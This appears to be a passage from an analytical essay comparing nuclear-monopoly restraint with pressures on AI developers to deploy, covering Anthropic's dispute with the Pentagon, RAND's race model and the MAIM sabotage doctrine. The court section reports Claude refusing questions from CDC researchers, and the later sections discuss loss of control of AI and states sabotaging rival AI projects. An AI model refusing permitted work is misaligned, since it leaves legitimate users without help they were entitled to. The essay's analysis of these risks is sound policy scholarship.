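Soviet conventional forces were a second obstacle throughout the period. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1948. American war planners expected Soviet troops to overrun large parts of Western Europe, and by 1948 they hoped at best to stop the advance at the Rhine. An atomic attack would have exposed America's allies to invasion by an army that the bombs couldn't stop quickly. For this reason, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro doesn't count the United States of 1945–49 as the world's only great power.

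Quester puts more weight on morality and domestic politics. According to Blackwell's summary, he argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that the memoirs reflect later ideas about deterrence, so they aren't reliable evidence of what Truman thought in the 1940s.

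Better evidence comes from July 1948, during the blockade, when Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Truman told a meeting the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. But in September Truman told his defence secretary, James Forrestal, that he would use it if he had to. His revulsion seems to have made him more reluctant to use the bomb without ruling it out.

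Officials also gave moral and practical reasons together for not attacking. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't force a Soviet surrender. When both kinds of reason supported the same decision, the documents can't show which would have been enough alone.

The last explanation is the nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces how this belief developed after 1945 and argues that it shaped later American decisions, including in Vietnam. But the taboo was still weak in the early 1950s. In 1953, Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to destroy it.

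The taboo therefore explains little of the restraint before 1949, and was more a result of it. *Containing the Atom* argues that some officials deliberately helped build a tradition of non-use between 1945 and 1950, although armies had previously kept using new weapons once they had them. Each year without use made using the bomb harder to justify, so waiting reduced both the pressure to use it and the American advantage.

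The Soviet army and the shortage of American bombs are enough to explain why a cautious president would reject preventive war before 1949. Moral objections probably mattered more afterwards, as the arsenal grew. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) cautions that neither theorists nor historians have fully explained the important American choices about nuclear weapons, and the American nuclear monopoly is only one case.

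### Do stronger countries use force more often?

A single case can't show how military strength affects behaviour in general. In a statistical test, Fordham (2004), in *A Very Sharp Sword*, found that greater American capabilities led to more frequent use of force.

One objection is that governments build the forces they already intend to use. If a government plans an invasion, buys landing ships and then invades, the plan caused both the purchase and the invasion, even though the ships came first. Similarly, a country that expects trouble will both arm and fight more, so a simple correlation would make its weapons look like the cause of the fighting.

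Fordham considered this objection and found that past uses of force influenced which capabilities the United States built, but he found only weak evidence that decision-makers could anticipate which ones they would need. This is plausible, since a major weapon takes years to develop and the president who orders it has often left office before it is ready. Clinton's options in Bosnia, for example, depended heavily on aircraft that earlier presidents had bought for a war with the Soviet Union.

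Fordham's result is the best statistical support for the idea that having military capability encourages leaders to use it. It doesn't show that leaders felt they were losing something by waiting. A larger force may just give them a practical way to respond to more crises. Fordham also found that the link between military spending and the use of force had weakened as the United States moved towards fewer, more expensive weapons and better-paid personnel, so the kind of capability matters as well as the amount spent on it.

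Brookings' *Force and Foreign Policy Revisited* argues that precise weapons can increase the temptation to use force by making few casualties seem likely. The summary of an essay collection by the political scientist Richard Betts similarly argues that easy victory over Iraq in 1991 misled later administrations into pursuing ambitious aims with limited force, which they used often but hesitantly. If so, some of the pressure to use force came from underestimating the effort and losses involved.

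#### War with only one great power

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) reports that some policymakers saw a unique opportunity to reshape the world and preserve American dominance permanently. It quotes Albright's question as an example of the mood. Political scientists disagreed about whether this dominance would bring peace. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it would, because no state could hope to win a contest with the United States.

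Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, replied that having only one great power prevents wars between great powers but makes other wars more likely. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could often get protection from the other. With only one great power, the small state has no protector, so it may build weapons or try to change the situation in its favour, and the great power may attack to stop it.

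By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, or 59% of the time. Those 22 years made up less than 10% of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's years at war. His figures imply that it was at war about 15% of the time before then.

The timing of the wars makes the comparison less striking. The 13 years of war were 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and 2001 to 2011 (Afghanistan and Iraq). From 1990 to 2000, the United States was at war in two of the 11 years, or 18%, which is close to the earlier rate. It was just as dominant in those years as in 2001. Most of the increase followed the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, though dominance may help explain why the American response included overthrowing two governments.

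In Monteiro's theory, frequent war comes from dominance combined with the choice to maintain or extend it. A dominant state that disengages can avoid most of the wars, but others may then fight each other. Monteiro doesn't claim to have tested the theory systematically. He points out that the period of US dominance is too short, and that the United States always made that choice, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stepped back.

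Data on armed disputes, which include conflicts short of full-scale war, also point towards more American initiative. Kushi (2023), in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*, reports that adversaries started a much smaller share of America's armed disputes after the Cold War, especially after 2001. Tufts Now's *U.S. Foreign Policy Increasingly Relies on Military Interventions* (2023) describes the change as a move to a "force first" policy. Both draw on the same research by Monica Duffy Toft and Sidita Kushi, so neither independently confirms the other. Part of the decline may also have come from weaker states becoming more careful about provoking the United States.

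In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro argues that American dominance could last a long time and would still bring frequent war. If he is right, fear that the advantage will soon end can't be the main explanation for these wars. They look more like the earlier calculation, in which victory is worth more than peace. A state that wants to change other countries' behaviour can gain from using force even when it isn't declining.

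### Possession, decline and use

The United States had great military strength when it invaded Iraq in 2003, and it justified the invasion as preventive. Bacevich recalls in *Tailors to the Emperor* that Presidents Kennedy and Reagan had both promised that the United States would never start a war. After the attacks of 2001, George W. Bush adopted a doctrine of preventive war, and his administration argued that the United States had to stop Iraq before its weapons became a greater threat. Investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

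The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a liberal democracy can start a preventive war. It doesn't disprove Quester's thesis, which concerns killing on the scale of an atomic attack. But the contrast with the 1940s suggests that expected losses were an important part of the earlier restraint. Iraq couldn't conquer America's allies in retaliation, and Bush's officials expected a quick victory.

Military superiority made force more attractive mainly when leaders already had a purpose for it and expected the target to do little harm in return. Both conditions held for Japan in 1945, Bosnia in 1995 and Iraq in 2003, but not for the Soviet Union. These cases support a modest version of the claim that possession encourages use, but not the claim that possession creates a reason to act.

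The shrinking lead did put pressure on American leaders, as Eisenhower's letter shows, but they mostly responded by trying to restore it. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman publicly ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. NSC-68 then called for a huge military build-up, which began after the Korean War started. Some of Truman's officers had wanted war, but the shrinking lead produced an arms race instead.

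## How AI capability differs from military power as a source of pressure

### Six differences and their limits

The United States has not dropped an atomic bomb on anyone since 1945, but it has benefited from its arsenal because other governments have had to take it into account. An AI model that nobody uses earns nothing, and if its developer keeps it secret, it can't deter anyone. A developer is therefore under more pressure to use what it has than a nuclear power is. The best counterexample is Claude Mythos Preview, which brought Anthropic influence while the public couldn't buy it. But that influence came from announcing the model and letting some organisations use it, which is closer to testing a weapon publicly than to keeping a bomb in storage.

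Using force also takes lives and money, and it is exceptional. A president who orders an attack has to explain why, and Albright had to argue for bombing in Bosnia against a general who wanted clear reasons first. Releasing models is an AI company's ordinary business, so the person who wants to delay a launch usually has to explain why, which adds to the pressure to deploy. Powell counted more than two dozen American uses of force in three years, though, which weakens the contrast.

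A rival's AI capability can be harder to observe than its weapons. Satellites photograph missile silos, and arms treaties have let inspectors check the totals. Even so, weapons can be hard to count, and the United States badly overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s. A developer can use a model in-house for months before a rival hears of it, so a leader has to allow for the chance that others are closer than they seem. This can make waiting feel more dangerous, although in some formal models of competition, ignorance made competitors more careful.

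Releasing a model lets rivals copy its answers, which can reduce the pressure to release it. Using a weapon against an enemy, by contrast, rarely helps the enemy build one like it. The atomic bomb is a partial exception, because its use on Hiroshima showed every government that such a weapon worked.

A developer can use AI to build better AI, so internal use may widen its lead, and each week of delay may reduce that gain. Bombing a city doesn't improve the aircraft used, but conquest can add to a country's military power. Germany took over Czechoslovakia's arms factories in 1939 and invaded France the next year partly with Czech-built tanks.

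Finally, a government decides whether to use force, but the decision to deploy AI is made by a company that answers to investors, customers and the state. More people can therefore push for deployment, and they may want different things. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic filed for its share sale weeks after Amodei had argued for slowing development. But some companies protect their managers from outside pressure. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, and a trust that owns no shares elects four of the seven directors. An opinion piece in The Business Times concludes that this control lets Amodei say no to the Pentagon.

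### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to conduct offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

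In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

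Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would cut it off from defence work and designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

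Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The military still wanted Claude after the ban. Officials kept negotiating and wrote that "we are very close here". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an earlier Al Jazeera report that American forces also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

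#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Instead, it said it did not trust Anthropic, citing the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but not that it could ban its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

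The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. Its order identified Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the label, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

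The judges disagreed mainly about motive. The law in Lin's case requires a hostile purpose, but the majority in Washington held that the law in its case doesn't. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found the risk reasonable partly because Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both laws required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

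On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

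Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk still stands. Defence contractors may have to report where they use its products in government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for war activities.

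#### Did the pressure come from Anthropic's lead?

The department would probably have made the same demand of a company ranked third in capability. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The talks had also begun months before Anthropic had a model as capable as Mythos. Michael explained the designation on CNBC by saying that Anthropic wouldn't allow battlefield management or weapons development. His list includes more than the two refusals in the court record, but it is also a complaint about control.

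Claude's quality may have intensified the dispute. With an equally good replacement ready, the department could have let the contract end, especially since Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Threatening to compel supply makes sense only if the product is hard to replace. But a supplier can be hard to replace because its software is already running in classified systems, even if a rival's model is better. Hegseth also chose to apply the label rather than compel supply, and a government that urgently needed the best model would be unlikely to ban it.

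Hegseth said that none of the Pentagon's other vendors had raised Anthropic's concerns. Within a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon could accept limits that matched its own rules but not a supplier's right to set different ones. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

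The direct loss to Anthropic was small. An agreement worth $100 million a year is less than 0.2% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. The label put much more revenue at risk because it also affected sales to defence contractors, and Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. Even so, its revenue kept growing very fast. Strong demand from other customers made it easier to refuse, and so probably gave Anthropic some protection from the state.

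The department has a serious argument for control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says that a company shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight wars. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude as well.

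Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, warned the appeals court that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a label. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief. If they are right, the state's pressure affects every developer that wants to restrict how its models are used, whether or not it is ahead. That pressure is to deploy on the government's terms rather than to deploy soon.

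### How a company's lead becomes a national one

A government benefits from a company's lead only if it can use the model or deny it to other countries. It can buy access, compel supply or restrict exports. It can also benefit without acting, as the country's businesses adopt the model.

How a country's AI companies rank against each other matters much less to the government than to the companies. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of the best Chinese model and OpenAI is six months ahead. The American lead is eight months, but if the Pentagon can't use Claude, the military's lead is only six. If OpenAI then catches up with Anthropic, the military no longer loses any capability by excluding Claude. The former officials similarly cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what it loses by excluding Anthropic.

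National competition can put pressure on a developer that has no lead of its own. A government worried about China may want all its leading companies to move faster, including the one in third place.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces this competition to a game between two countries. Each country chooses, without knowing what the other will do, either a baseline pace of development or a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence first.

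The country that gets the technology first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting it later. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than 50%.

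Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Before the cost, this is worth

(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

The result depends on whether that gain is greater than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 20. The two countries can then expect:

| Shared cost of acceleration | Both baseline | One accelerates, one doesn't | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
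| c = 10 | 60 each | 70 and 30 | 50 each |
| c = 30 | 60 each | 50 and 10 | 30 each |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 if both had held back. When c is 30, neither country gains by abandoning a shared baseline, so restraint can last. But a race can also last, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by joining in and only 10 by holding back.

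Abraham and colleagues call the version with the higher cost a coordination game. In this example, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival has less than a one-in-three chance of accelerating. Two governments that both want restraint can still race if neither trusts the other, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways to verify what a rival is doing.

A race is always stable in this model because the first country to accelerate creates all the expected harm, and the second adds none. If the second added more than 20 to each country's expected harm in the example, a country would do better to hold back when its rival races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

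In another version of the model, countries choose again in each round until artificial general intelligence arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in each round before then. Restraint is easier when the arrival seems distant. Suppose c is 10 and each country commits to one pace. If the chance of arrival in each round is 10%, restraint is stable as long as it earns a country at least 1.2 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be more than 10.

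Countries that can react to each other's choices can also sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This works if arrival is unlikely enough in any one round, both countries gain more per round from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration, and each notices when the other accelerates.

Neither country in the example starts ahead, so the pressure comes from the hope of gaining a lead, as in Gan's model of three companies. If one country did start ahead, it would have less reason to accelerate first. Suppose it would win 90% of the time at the baseline pace. Accelerating could then raise its chance by at most ten percentage points, which is worth 8, less than the 10 it would lose by accelerating. The follower has much more to gain, and if the follower accelerates, the leader has no reason in this model to hold back.

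The model also assumes that countries direct their companies. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes that less plausible for the United States. Companies might race for customers even if both governments preferred a slower pace.

### Would rivals sabotage a state that got too far ahead?

The loser in RAND's game accepts defeat and adopts the winner's technology. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a rival state would interfere before that happened. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was Google's chief executive, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

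*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state's attempt to dominate through superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to find hidden nuclear submarines, stop incoming missiles or otherwise remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. Rivals who foresee this have a reason to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks that spoil training and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres.

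Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

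Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival state would lose 100 units of value if another state became dominant, and 30 from retaliation if it sabotaged that state's AI project. If sabotage works 60% of the time, it is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the project has more than a 50% chance of leading to dominance. A lead of a few months in ordinary language models is unlikely to convince the rival that the chance is that high.

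If the threat is credible, it gives a state near dominance a reason to slow down rather than deploy. But the state could also hide the project, or hurry to finish before anyone can stop it. A very large lead could therefore be more dangerous to hold than a moderate one.

The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* works only if rivals can see and damage each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that they probably can do both while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing a model and weak enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage it. A developer that protects its model's files better, as Anthropic says it is doing, could make that balance harder to keep.

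A rival would also have trouble knowing when to attack. A nuclear test is visible, while AI may improve through many small steps, none of which obviously leads to dominance. A government could attack over an ordinary training run or wait too long.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sabotage would come before anyone had used the new capability, so it is closer to preventive war.

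Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States do sometimes carry out such attacks, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq was much less able to retaliate than the United States or China would be today.

### When deployment is the contest

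Having the best AI model may matter less to a country than how widely its people use good ones. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that a country that builds AI into its factories, transport and public services will gain more than one with a slightly better model. It draws on Jeffrey Ding's argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that wide use of a technology usually brings greater returns than small improvements in performance.

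Suppose a country would gain 100 if all its companies used today's AI. If half of them use it, the country gains 50. A rival with a model that is 10% better, but with only 40% of its companies using it, gains 44, so the country with the worse model gains more.

Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead in adoption. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Only 40% of American and European companies had integrated AI into their work.

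This evidence is weaker than it looks. Robots and automated ports don't depend on frontier language models, so they are mostly evidence that China is good at industrial automation. Higher trust doesn't necessarily lead to more productive use. Klaassen and McDonald give no comparable figure for the share of Chinese companies that use AI, and their article is an opinion piece that takes its figures from other sources.

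If Klaassen and McDonald are right about adoption, countries compete through deployment, and a country falls behind every month its businesses don't use AI. That creates pressure to deploy, but it applies to a country in second place as much as to the leader. Klaassen and McDonald also say that models close to the frontier are good enough for most industrial work, which would give a leading company little reason to rush out its newest model. Businesses can keep adopting the previous model while the developer tests the next one.

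Easy adoption also weakens the race in RAND's model by raising B, the value of coming second. In the example with a cost of 10, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 20 to 10 if B rises from 20 to 60. If B rises above 60, restraint becomes stable. But the model combines the benefits of developing AI with those of adopting it, so it can't show what happens when one country concentrates on invention and the other on use. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the United States and China may already be doing this.

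Klaassen and McDonald argue that Western countries need independent testing and protection for workers, because people who distrust AI will resist using it. A release that goes badly could slow adoption more than a delay would have. This is plausible for hospitals and factories, where a failure can injure people, but less so for consumer products, since ChatGPT spread very quickly when the public had little evidence about its safety.
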